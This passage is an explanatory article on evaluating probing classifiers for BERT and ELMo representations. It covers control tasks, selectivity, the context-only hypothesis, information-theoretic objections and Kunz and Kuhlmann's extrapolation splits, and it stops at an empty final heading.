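# Extrapolation splits: testing probes on harder data than they were trained on

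## What does a probe's accuracy show, and what do control tasks add?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states of a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, places the peak of probing between 2016 and 2019, when studies found many properties that probes could predict from a network's activations. A high score may mean that the model encodes the property, but it may also mean that the probe learned the task from its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a first check, which compares a probe's score with its score on random labels. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) proposed another, the extrapolation split, which trains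 a probe on easy examples and tests it only on hard ones.

### Representations, probes and two tasks

A language model converts each word of its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every word's vector using the vectors around it. A word's representation is its vector at a given layer. (Models often split a long word into pieces, each with its own vector; Kunz and Kuhlmann use the last piece's vector to represent the word.) At layer 0, before any of this recomputing, the representation depends only on the word itself. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has twelve further layers in its basic version. ELMo, from the same year, has two. Both models are long out of date, but researchers used them in most of the debate about probes.

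To build a probe, a researcher runs a labelled corpus through a language model, saves the vectors from one layer, and trains a classifier to predict each vector's label. The language model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes, for each possible label, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Many studies instead use a neural network with one or two hidden layers. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

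Part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling are two probing tasks that recur in this literature. Part-of-speech tagging asks for the word class of a single word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love is blind", where "love" is a noun. Elsewhere the same form is a verb, so the probe needs some information about the context. Dependency labelling asks for the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on, given the representations of both. In "greed can blind love", "love" is the direct object of its head, "blind". Simple probes on BERT usually tag parts of speech with more than 95% accuracy, and in the best layers they can label dependencies with more than 90%.

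### Why a high score proves little by itself

Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the blog post that accompanied their paper, gives the example of a camera. One can train a network to label the camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera had learned image classification. In 2019 it was only an assumption that the representation was lossless, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different representations to different inputs. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact input text from the activations.

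Hewitt and Liang's results show that a probe's accuracy can fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, and a probe with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech from the output with 97.1% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training had contributed nothing to that layer's information about parts of speech.

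### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task is a task that no representation can have encoded in advance, so that the probe has to do all the learning. To construct one for tagging, Hewitt and Liang go through the vocabulary and draw a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word form as opposed to its individual occurrences. They draw from the same 45 tags as in the real task, in roughly the same proportions. "Walk" might draw the adverb tag, and then every "walk" in the corpus, in training and test sentences alike, counts as an adverb whatever the sentence around it. They relabel the corpus in this way, train the same kind of probe on the same representations, and measure its accuracy. Since the random tags have no connection with grammar, the probe can succeed only by working out which word a vector belongs to and remembering the tag for that word. On a word that never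 occurred in training it has to guess. The last step is a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the probing task − accuracy on its control task

They obtained the following figures for ELMo's first layer on the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. Accuracies are in percent, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Part-of-speech tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
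|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on the random one. Cutting the layer to 10 units lowers tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point and memorisation by twelve points, which suggests that the probes then in common use were far bigger than tagging required. Dropout, the popular remedy, which switches off random units during training, did not help. With a moderate amount, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

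Low selectivity is evidence about what a probe could do. A probe that reproduces 92.8% of random tags can read word identity out of ELMo's vectors and keep something like a lookup table. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a lookup table would also get many real tags right. But the control task is a separate training run with separate labels, so it doesn't show whether the probe trained on the real tags used lookup. Low selectivity also doesn't mean that the representation lacks the property. In dependency edge prediction, a harder task where the probe has to find a word's head, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless allow that one might prefer such a probe there, because it finds information about syntactic trees that the simpler kind (89.0%) misses. *Geometrically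 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) likewise reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of dependencies throughout the training of two models, because word identity is easier to decode than either quantity.

Some direct evidence suggests that unselective probes make a characteristic kind of error. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the corpus labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. From reading through the errors, Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the larger probe had combined two separate signals, the plural ending and the word's status as part of a name, into a distinction that ELMo does not make.

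Selectivity is more useful for comparing layers. Linear probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which had led people to think that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps probes do well on the first layer because it is closer to the input and word identity is easier to recover from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says that the results reopen the question but don't confirm this explanation. Selectivity also separates the random-weight network from the trained second layer. Their accuracies were nearly the same (97.1% and 97.0%), but their selectivities were 1.6 and 8.8.

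*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) ran control tasks on 25 models newer than ELMo, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and again found linear probes more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Selectivity for inflection (past tense, plural and so on) was between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. For the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", it stayed close to zero even where accuracy was very high. Li and Subramani take this as a sign of surface correlations, which is reasonable, but a word's spelling almost determines its base form, so a control task that also assigns labels by spelling could hardly be much harder than the real task. Control tasks were more clearly useful in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), where a probe for the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time across six models. The control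 probe scored 88 to 99%, so without it the study would have counted six false positives.

### The context-only hypothesis

Besides memorizing a label for each word, a probe could take a second shortcut that control tasks don't rule out. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) points out that a word's vector may contain information about neighbouring words, which the probe could use to work out the grammar itself. Defenders of probing had argued that a probe given one word's vector at a time cannot draw inferences from the rest of the sentence, so if it gets the grammar right, the grammar must already be in the vector. That argument assumes the vector contains no information about the other words. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this assumption by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single BERT vector, with a vocabulary of 8,282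 words to choose from. They trained a separate probe for each position up to three words away on either side.

The probe correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time from layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from layer 2. The best result was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. At layer 0, where a vector contains no context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%. If anything, these numbers understate the information in the vectors, because the right word in the wrong inflection counts as an error even though it would be almost as useful for most purposes.

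From a word's neighbours, a probe could infer a good deal of grammar for itself. For example, the word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective. The context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses nothing but the identity of neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann treat this as a null hypothesis. Anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in a representation should be able to reject it, and in their view none of the usual safeguards makes that possible.

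High selectivity on a control task doesn't show whether a probe uses syntax or neighbouring words. Neither helps it predict a random tag, so in both cases the probe would do better on the real task than on the control. Baselines that give each word type a random vector have the same weakness. Comparing a higher layer with layer 0 doesn't help either, because layer 0 has no information about neighbouring words, and adding that information could account for the whole improvement. A network with random weights is a better baseline, since it does mix context into each vector. But a trained network may simply compress the same context more usefully, or keep a different part of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that nobody can say what a difference in accuracy reflects without knowing exactly what the two sets of vectors contain.

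The remaining safeguard is to weaken the probe by using a linear classifier, a few hidden units or a small training set. The idea is that a weak probe can find only information that is easy to extract from the representation. Kunz and Kuhlmann object that no one has proved that any particular combination of probe and dataset is too weak to learn the task from context. They looked in learning theory for a lower bound that would show this and found none.

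They also tested the restrictions. If BERT's layer 6, the best layer for their dependency tasks, encodes grammatical relations, its advantage over layer 0 should grow as training data become scarce. Instead, probes on layer 0 were more accurate than probes on layer 6 at labelling dependencies with up to 1,024 training examples, and at deciding whether one word is the head of another with up to 512. An informal look at the results suggested that the layer 0 probes learned the easiest relations faster, such as that between a noun and its article, perhaps because a word like "the" has a clean vector there that is easy to memorise. ELMo's plain word vectors did worse than its first contextual layer at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each word vector to a copy of itself, to match the length of the contextual vectors. The doubled vectors contain no new information, yet they did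 better than the contextual layer in the small-data runs. With all the data, they scored about 73%, as they had before doubling, against 85.7% for the contextual layer. It is hard to put much trust in a small-data ranking that duplicating the vectors can reverse.

None of this establishes the context-only hypothesis. Like a control task, the neighbouring-word experiment shows what a probe could use, but not what the tagging or labelling probe does use. Kunz and Kuhlmann claim only that the hypothesis is not trivially false, which is enough for their aim of placing the burden of proof on anyone who infers linguistic structure from a probe's score.

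### The information-theoretic objection

For Pimentel and colleagues the whole contrast between extracting structure and learning the task is a mistake. They propose to measure what a representation R encodes about a label T by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowledge of R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average loss gives an estimate that is too high, and better probes give closer estimates. A deliberately weak probe therefore gives a worse estimate, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. If the information is in the representation, a perfect probe will find it, and there is "no difference" between the probe finding the information and learning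 the task.

Processing data cannot add information, so BERT's representations cannot contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself. If each representation is also unique to its sentence and position, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then none of that information is lost. This would be true whatever BERT had learned, so we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but not about BERT.

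Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a table that returns the training tag for words it has seen and the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. In response to the mistagged plurals, they argue that the more powerful probe is more accurate overall and so less likely to mislead.

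Pimentel and colleagues' measurements don't match the theory, however. They compared the multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word type a single fixed vector, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors should be at least as informative as fastText's, because the identity of the word can be recovered from them. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by about 4% of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the theoretically impossible results to finite training data. That seems right, but it means that real probes' results depend on how accessible the information is as well as on whether it is present, and accessibility is what most people who preferred simple probes already cared about. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge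 this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but don't attempt one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 470.

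Kunz and Kuhlmann largely agree with both papers, and hold that restricted probes support conclusions only about how easy a task is to learn from a representation. A description length does not identify which features made the labels easy to compress, and easily extracted information about neighbouring words might make them just as easy to compress as syntax would. Their proposal of the following year leaves the probe unchanged and controls what its training examples contain.

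## How is an extrapolation split built, and how does it differ from a control task?

Researchers usually divide a labelled corpus at random, so a probe's test sentences closely resemble its training sentences. Classifiers are good at handling such familiar inputs, which machine-learning researchers call interpolation. Neural networks have often been bad at extrapolation, which means handling inputs outside the range of the training data. In 2021, Kunz and Kuhlmann cited failures including transformers that broke down on sequences longer than those they were trained on, and a large relative of BERT that could compare people's ages only within a restricted range.

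Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a superficial cue that works on easy examples need not work on hard ones, whereas linguistic categories such as "noun" apply to both. If a probe trained only on easy examples still does well on hard ones, it has probably learned to use something general. The better it does, the stronger the evidence that it uses abstract linguistic knowledge in the representation. They assume this link without proving it. It is plausible for cues that stop working on the hard examples, but some superficial cues work equally well on both.

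### Where the idea came from

One precedent comes from visual reasoning. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver picks the image that completes a three-by-three grid. For example, the shapes might change shade steadily along each row. In the extrapolation version, the training puzzles used colours and sizes from the lower half of the range and the test puzzles used the upper half, so a network had to apply a familiar rule to values it had not seen in training.

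Kunz and Kuhlmann mention that ResNets, a popular family of image networks, scored barely above chance on such extrapolation tests. But Barrett and colleagues found that ResNets also did poorly when the training and test puzzles differed only slightly, so this failure is weak evidence about extrapolation. A probe's low score on hard examples would be ambiguous in the same way, so an extrapolation split needs a baseline.

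In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) says that sorting examples by difficulty was inspired by curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy examples first and harder ones later. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, divide the method into a scoring function, which ranks examples by difficulty, and a pacing function, which sets how quickly the harder ones are introduced. They scored images by a classifier's confidence, using either a classifier built on a large network trained on other images or the network itself after an ordinary round of training. An extrapolation split has a scoring function but no pacing function, because the hard examples are never used in training.

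Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits make language systems look better than they are. For seven tasks, they put roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set and trained on the rest. One task was to detect from BERT's representation of a sentence whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probe removed 81% of a random baseline's error under a random split, 70% under the length split and only 45% on new text of a similar kind. Søgaard and colleagues wanted realistic estimates of performance, while Kunz and Kuhlmann, who don't cite this work, wanted to find out what kind of features a probe uses.

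### Building the split

Kunz and Kuhlmann probed all 13 layers, counting layer 0, of BERT base uncased, an English model that ignores capitalization. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for five passes through the training data. They randomly drew 1,000 training sentences from the training section of the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text with grammatical annotations, and 1,000 test sentences from its development section. Preliminary runs with the full corpus showed the same trends.

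An example is a tagged word or, for dependency labelling, a labelled pair of head and dependent. Kunz and Kuhlmann give each example e a hardness score m(e), choose two cut-offs, and form two sets:

easy set: all examples with m(e) < m₁

hard set: all examples with m(e) > m₂

Examples between the cut-offs belong to neither set. Kunz and Kuhlmann train the probe on the easy examples from the first sample of sentences and test it on the hard examples from the second. They repeat this with ten random seeds, take each probe's best accuracy over its five epochs, and average the results. Choosing the best epoch afterwards probably makes all their accuracies slightly too high.

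They tried six hardness scores. In the table, w is a word form and t its correct tag.

| Hardness score | Task | m(e) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Both | Number of words in the sentence | Under 17 | Over 29 |
| Arc length | Dependency labelling | Distance in words between head and dependent | Under 2 | Over 4 |
| Tag proportions | Tagging | 1 − f(w, t) | Below the median | Above the 75th percentile |
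| Most frequent tag | Tagging | 0 if t is the commonest tag for w, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | Both | Average loss of ten trained classifiers on e | Below the median | Above the 75th percentile |
| Speed of learning | Both | 1 / (c + 1) | Below the median | Above the 75th percentile |

The cut-offs for sentence length come from a 1949 readability scale by Rudolf Flesch and Alan Gould. On this scale, sentences of under 17 words are at worst "fairly easy", a level that 88% of adults could understand, and sentences of over 29 words are "very difficult", a level that only 4.5% could understand. Kunz and Kuhlmann also ran a version with the median (23 words) and the 75th percentile (34 words) as cut-offs, so its easy set includes sentences that are not easy on the readability scale.

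If the head is the j-th word of the sentence and the dependent is the k-th, the arc length is |j − k|. In "greed can blind love", the arc from "blind" to its object "love" has length 1, and the arc from "blind" to its subject "greed" has length 2. The easy set contains only arcs shorter than the median length of 2, which connect adjacent words, and the hard set contains only arcs longer than the 75th percentile of 4. Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried a milder version with m₁ = 3, which adds arcs of length 2 to the easy set.

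The two tag-based scores depend on f(w, t), the share of word form w's occurrences in the training sample that have tag t. A word absent from the training sample gets the maximum tag-proportions score of 1. The most-frequent-tag criterion has only two values, so it needs no percentiles and leaves no examples out. Under a literal reading of its formula, every unseen word also counts as hard, because it has no most frequent tag.

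For the last two scores, Kunz and Kuhlmann first train ten classifiers with the probe's design on the whole training sample. The loss score is the average of −log p over these classifiers, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. It closely resembles Hacohen and Weinshall's second scoring method. Because the classifiers share the probe's design, the hard test examples are roughly the ones that such probes are known to get wrong, and Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that this can be seen as circular. Averaging over ten classifiers reduces the influence of any single one but does not remove the circularity.

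Speed of learning uses the same classifiers early in their training, after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 batches of 64 examples. Here c is the number of correct predictions for an example across all seven checkpoints and all ten classifiers, so it ranges from 0 to 70. The score ranges from 1/71, for an example that every classifier gets right at every checkpoint, to 1, for an example that no classifier gets right at any checkpoint.

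An easy set can differ from the full training set in more than difficulty. Hacohen and Weinshall kept class proportions constant when they selected easy images, to avoid bias. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe no such step, so some labels may be rare in their easy set. For example, the verb of a subordinate clause is seldom next to the verb it depends on, so adjacent pairs may include very few examples of that relation. If a probe trained only on those pairs mislabels long arcs of this kind, the reason may be that it had too few examples of the label.

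### Three accuracies and two kinds of loss

For every layer and hardness score, Kunz and Kuhlmann report three accuracies:

| Accuracy | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | All |
| Hard-test baseline | All | Hard only |
| Extrapolation | Easy only | Hard only |

They call the hard-test baseline the "control setup", but it has nothing to do with control tasks, since all its labels are real. With its help one can divide the total drop in accuracy into two parts:

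standard − extrapolation = (standard − hard-test baseline) + (hard-test baseline − extrapolation)

The first bracket measures how much harder the hard examples are for a probe with ordinary training, since only the test examples change. The second bracket is the extrapolation gap, the accuracy the probe loses because it never trained on hard examples. Only the training examples change in this bracket.

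If extrapolation accuracy is significantly below the baseline, Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the probe cannot extrapolate from easy examples, and that there is no evidence it uses linguistic knowledge in the representation. If extrapolation accuracy is similar to the baseline, they do not draw this conclusion, because the test set may be hard for any probe.

The easy set is also smaller than the full training set, in some experiments only half the size, which alone could make a probe less accurate. To check this, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes on a random half of the standard training set, and accuracy fell by at most 1%. A gap of ten or twenty points must therefore come mostly from the kind of examples that are missing.

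### A worked example

Suppose that "book" occurs ten times in the training sample, eight times as a noun and twice as a verb, as in "to book a flight". (These counts are invented.) The tag-proportions scores are

noun: 1 − 8/10 = 0.2

verb: 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

Under the most-frequent-tag criterion, "book" scores 0 as a noun and 1 as a verb. The easy training set therefore keeps the eight noun uses and drops the two verb uses, and the hard test set contains "book" only as a verb.

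A probe could identify the word a vector belongs to and look up that word's most common tag in a table. It would tag every "book" as a noun, so it would be right on every easy case of "book" and wrong on every hard one. The same is true of every other word in the training sample. It would have to guess on unseen words in the hard set, so its overall accuracy there might be a little above zero. A split based on tag proportions is less strict. A word that is a noun four times, a verb three times and an adjective three times has a score of 0.6 even for its most common tag. If 0.6 is above the cut-off, the hard set includes cases that the lookup probe gets right.

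Suppose that "book" is also a noun 80% of the time in the test sample, and count only this word. This probe's standard accuracy is then 80%. The hard-test baseline is 0%, because a lookup probe trained on all ten examples still predicts "noun" every time. Extrapolation accuracy is also 0%. The whole 80-point drop falls in the first bracket, and the extrapolation gap is zero even though the probe doesn't use context. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if extrapolation accuracy is high.

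A probe that can use context can have a large gap. When it trains on all the examples, it needs more than the word itself to label the two verbs correctly. In the easy set, every word form has just one tag (leaving aside ties), so the probe can predict every label from the word alone, without learning to use context. It may then fail on "to book a flight" even if BERT's vectors clearly distinguish the verb from the noun.

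### Comparison with control tasks

A control task would give "book" one random tag, perhaps adverb, in all ten places. Pimentel and colleagues object that giving a word the same tag everywhere makes the task unlike natural language. The most-frequent-tag split keeps the real labels and puts the ambiguity into the test set.

The easy training set resembles a control task in that a known word's label depends only on the word, so a probe could fit either one with a lookup table. The same table would also work on the control task's test set, but it would give the wrong answer for every known word in the hard test set. The control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise, while the split tests whether what the probe learned from real labels carries over to cases where memorisation fails.

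A control task can reveal spare capacity that an extrapolation split would miss, since a very large probe might extrapolate well and still be able to memorise thousands of random tags. This information is useful for choosing between probe designs, and getting it doesn't require deciding what makes an example hard. The random labels do need some thought for each new task. For dependency edge prediction, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its head is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

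Control-task accuracy also may not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the usual classifier with a prompt to the model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, less than twenty points below its accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. Other experiments in the study suggested otherwise. The study therefore questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. This doubt seems justified, because memorising a tag for each word is much easier when the vectors make the word easy to identify.

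An extrapolation split can expose a shortcut that a probe takes on the real task, which selectivity cannot do. High selectivity does not rule out the context-only hypothesis, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they describe it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Splitting by arc length partly tests whether a probe relies on neighbouring words. When the head and dependent are adjacent, information about a vector's neighbour is information about the other word of the pair, but at a distance of five words it no longer is. The most-frequent-tag split is less useful for this. A probe that has learned to expect a verb after "to" will correctly tag "book" in "to book a flight", so success on this split is evidence against a lookup table but does not rule out the context-only hypothesis.

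Kunz and Kuhlmann compare their method mainly with the restrictions that Hewitt and Liang placed on probes and their training data. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400, which made probes more selective for tagging but significantly lowered their accuracy at finding heads. A random tenth of a corpus has roughly the same mixture of examples as the whole, so it is hard to say what the probe has missed. When the split is by arc length or most frequent tag, we know exactly which examples are missing, and Kunz and Kuhlmann reasonably count this as an advantage in control and transparency. They claim it only for suitable hardness scores, and it hardly applies to loss, where the hard examples may have nothing recognisable in common.

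Kunz and Kuhlmann did not measure selectivity, so we don't know how many random tags their 64-unit probe could have memorised from the same BERT vectors, or whether the probe is also most selective on the layers from which it extrapolates best.

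## What did the tests on BERT find, and what do they prove?

In 2021, Kunz and Kuhlmann found that probes trained only on easy examples did worse on hard examples than probes with ordinary training. The gap depended heavily on how they scored hardness. It was a point or two when they sorted words by sentence length, nearly forty points when they sorted word pairs by arc length, and even larger when they sorted by speed of learning.

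### Results by hardness score

The ranges in the table run across BERT's 13 layers, and "points" are percentage points. "Standard" means a probe trained and tested on examples of every difficulty.

| Hardness score | Task | Hard-test baseline | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Tagging | Near standard | Mostly 1–2 points below baseline, never more than 3 |
| Sentence length | Dependency labelling | Near standard | Up to 8 points below standard |
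| Arc length, training on length 1 | Dependency labelling | Up to 85% | At most 46% |
| Arc length, training on lengths 1 and 2 | Dependency labelling | Up to 85% | At most 62% |
| Most frequent tag | Tagging | 11–35 points below standard | 23–42 points below standard |
| Tag proportions | Tagging | Slightly better than for most frequent tag | Closer to baseline than for most frequent tag |
| Speed of learning | Both | About the same as standard | Furthest below baseline of all the scores |
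| Loss | Tagging | Lowest of all the scores | Near baseline, but collapses in layers 6–8 |
| Loss | Dependency labelling | Lowest of all the scores | Well below baseline |

Splitting by sentence length made the least difference. Halving the training set at random can lower a probe's accuracy by up to a point, so much of the tagging gap probably comes from having fewer examples. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because long sentences contain many easy words and short ones can contain difficult constructions. The 8-point drop for dependency labelling occurred at layer 10, using cut-offs from the readability scale. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that sentence length is a more meaningful criterion for tasks that depend more on wider context.

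Sorting by arc length had a much larger effect. A probe trained on adjacent pairs labelled at most 46% of the long arcs correctly, whichever layer it used. Long arcs are somewhat harder for any probe, but the baseline still reached 85%, so most of the drop came from the missing training examples.

For the most-frequent-tag split, both the baseline and the extrapolation probe did worst in the first layers. If both probes had their lowest scores in the same layers and their highest scores in the same layers, the extrapolation gap was about 7 points in the worst layers and 12 in the best. The baseline would then also show most of the loss in the early layers. Some loss is unavoidable at layer 0, even for the baseline, because the noun "book" and the verb "book" have the same vector there.

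Under tag proportions, about half of the hard examples have the most frequent tag for their word form. The baseline improved a little, and the extrapolation gap shrank.

Sorting by speed of learning produced the largest gap and the least convincing hard set. A probe trained on all the data did about as well on the "hard" examples as on the whole test set, and for dependency labelling it did slightly better on them in every layer except layer 0. So these examples take longer to learn, but they aren't hard for a fully trained probe. Extrapolation accuracy still fell sharply, and it kept falling in the higher layers, whereas probes for syntax usually do best in the middle layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann explain that the easy set contains only patterns that classifiers learn very quickly. A pattern with too few examples to be learned early may disappear from the training data altogether, leaving the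 probe nothing to extrapolate from.

When loss is the score, a low baseline is expected. The unexpected result is that extrapolation accuracy for tagging collapses in layers 6 to 8, where the standard probe and the baseline do best. Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute the difference between standard and extrapolation accuracy largely to how they built the test set, but that cannot explain the collapse, because the baseline is tested on the same examples.

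### Choosing a hardness score

Kunz and Kuhlmann prefer the arc length and most frequent tag scores, partly because they are transparent and partly because they separate easier examples from harder ones, as the baseline confirms. Speed of learning does not separate them, and loss is the least transparent score.

Both preferred scores also apply to other tasks. The most-frequent-tag criterion works for any task where each word gets one of a limited number of labels, such as recognising names or choosing between the senses of a word. Arc length works for tasks on pairs of words, such as deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

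Kunz similarly reports in the 2024 thesis that the results "vary greatly across scoring functions", and that the clearest differences came from the splits with the best-motivated cut-offs. Kunz takes this to mean that arbitrary cut-offs do not create a true extrapolation test. That seems right, although the cut-offs for arc length were only percentiles that happened to leave a training set with a clear linguistic description. The same percentiles might not do so in another corpus or language.

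### Early and late layers

Kunz and Kuhlmann infer from the most-frequent-tag results that probes on the first layers rely heavily on information about the word form. Probes on later layers seem to use more general information, and so they extrapolate better.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's follow-up study, *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (2022), complicates this picture. They probed seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. They again used a probe with 64 hidden units and tested it separately on words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one. The training data contained both kinds, so accuracy on the less frequent tags corresponds to the hard-test baseline, not to extrapolation.

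Earlier studies had mostly looked for the layer with the highest accuracy. Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculated how much each layer adds to the one before it:

gain of layer i = accuracy from layer i − accuracy from layer i − 1

A second version replaced the first term with the accuracy of a probe that receives the joined vectors of both layers, so that information layer i has lost does not hide what it has added. The two versions gave similar results. The shares in the next table come from the second version and count only positive gains.

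| Average over seven models | Most frequent tag | Less frequent tag |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Layer with the largest gain | 2.1–2.3 | 1.3 |
| Layer 1's share of all gains | 24% | 35% |
| Share of layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% |

Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected models to learn the less frequent tags in deeper layers. In all seven models, accuracy peaks later for these tags, which fits the 2021 interpretation. But the largest gain comes earlier than for the most frequent tags, usually in layer 1, the first layer with information about context. In English BERT, accuracy on the less frequent tags peaks at layer 7, but layer 1 contributes 46% of the gains.

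So the later layers do better mainly because they build on information that is available almost from the start. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most important features "appear to be surprisingly shallow", because the first access to context brings the biggest improvement. One such feature could be the identity of neighbouring words, which probes in their 2020 experiments recovered best from layers 2 and 3. This is only a conjecture, because the 2022 study did not test which features its probes used. The study also doesn't show whether a probe trained on easy examples would improve most at layer 1.

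The results also varied widely between models. Layer 1's share of the gains for less frequent tags was 55% in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in language, training data and some training details, so Kunz and Kuhlmann don't try to explain the variation. They add that information can bypass layers in a transformer, which could make any layer-by-layer breakdown of the gains less reliable.

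### What a failure to extrapolate means

Kunz and Kuhlmann find no evidence in the arc-length results that the probe uses linguistic knowledge, even in the milder version with 62% accuracy. In their conclusion they are less strict and say that probes can apply patterns from easier examples to harder ones "to some extent". Kunz later described the ability to extrapolate as "limited, but not completely absent".

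The milder wording is more accurate. If better extrapolation is stronger evidence, a middling score should count as weak evidence. It is hard to say how weak, because Kunz and Kuhlmann compare the scores only with random guessing. A probe that did not use the vectors and always gave the most common label for long arcs would also beat random guessing.

A low score also doesn't show that BERT lacks the knowledge. Many features may fit the easy examples equally well, and training doesn't favour the one that also works on hard examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this, but reply that false positives are currently the more pressing problem in probing, because ordinary probes tend to overestimate what representations contain. This is a good reason to require that a probe extrapolate before crediting BERT with knowledge of grammar. It doesn't help interpret the probes that fail, and the main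 result in the two preferred splits is a partial failure.

Some of the arc-length gap may also come from labels that are rare among adjacent pairs, a cause Kunz and Kuhlmann don't discuss. In the corpus's annotation scheme, "soup" depends on "bowl" in "bowl of soup", and "dogs" depends on "cats" in "cats and dogs". A preposition or conjunction normally stands between the two words, so these arcs have a length of at least 2. Both relations also occur over long distances.

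A probe cannot predict a label it never saw in training. If a fifth of the long arcs had such labels, accuracy could not exceed 80%, however general the probe's features were. Adding arcs of length 2 brings back both relations above, which may account for part of the rise from 46% to 62%. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't give accuracies for each label, so we can't tell how large a part. A fairer comparison would use only labels that are common in both the easy and the hard set. The most-frequent-tag split is less vulnerable to this problem, since nearly every part of speech is the most frequent tag for some words and so remains in the training data.

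The choice of probe may matter too. Kunz and Kuhlmann used one design throughout, so their results depend on that design as much as on BERT. A linear probe, which was worse at memorising words in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, might have to use context more and so do better on the most-frequent-tag split. It might also do worse, if it struggles to extract the useful information about context. Running the same splits with several designs would settle this.

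Each probe's reported accuracy is the best of five passes through the training data, as measured on the test examples. This raises every probe's accuracy, but perhaps not equally. A probe trained on easy examples may learn fairly general features first and then start memorising words, so that its accuracy on hard examples peaks early and declines. Reporting the best pass would hide that decline, so the true gaps would be slightly larger than the published ones, and the conclusion that extrapolation is limited would be better supported. This is speculation, because the paper does not give the accuracies for each pass. Choosing among five passes is unlikely to explain gaps of twenty points, but it could matter for the gaps of one or two points found when difficulty is measured by sentence length.

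### What success would mean

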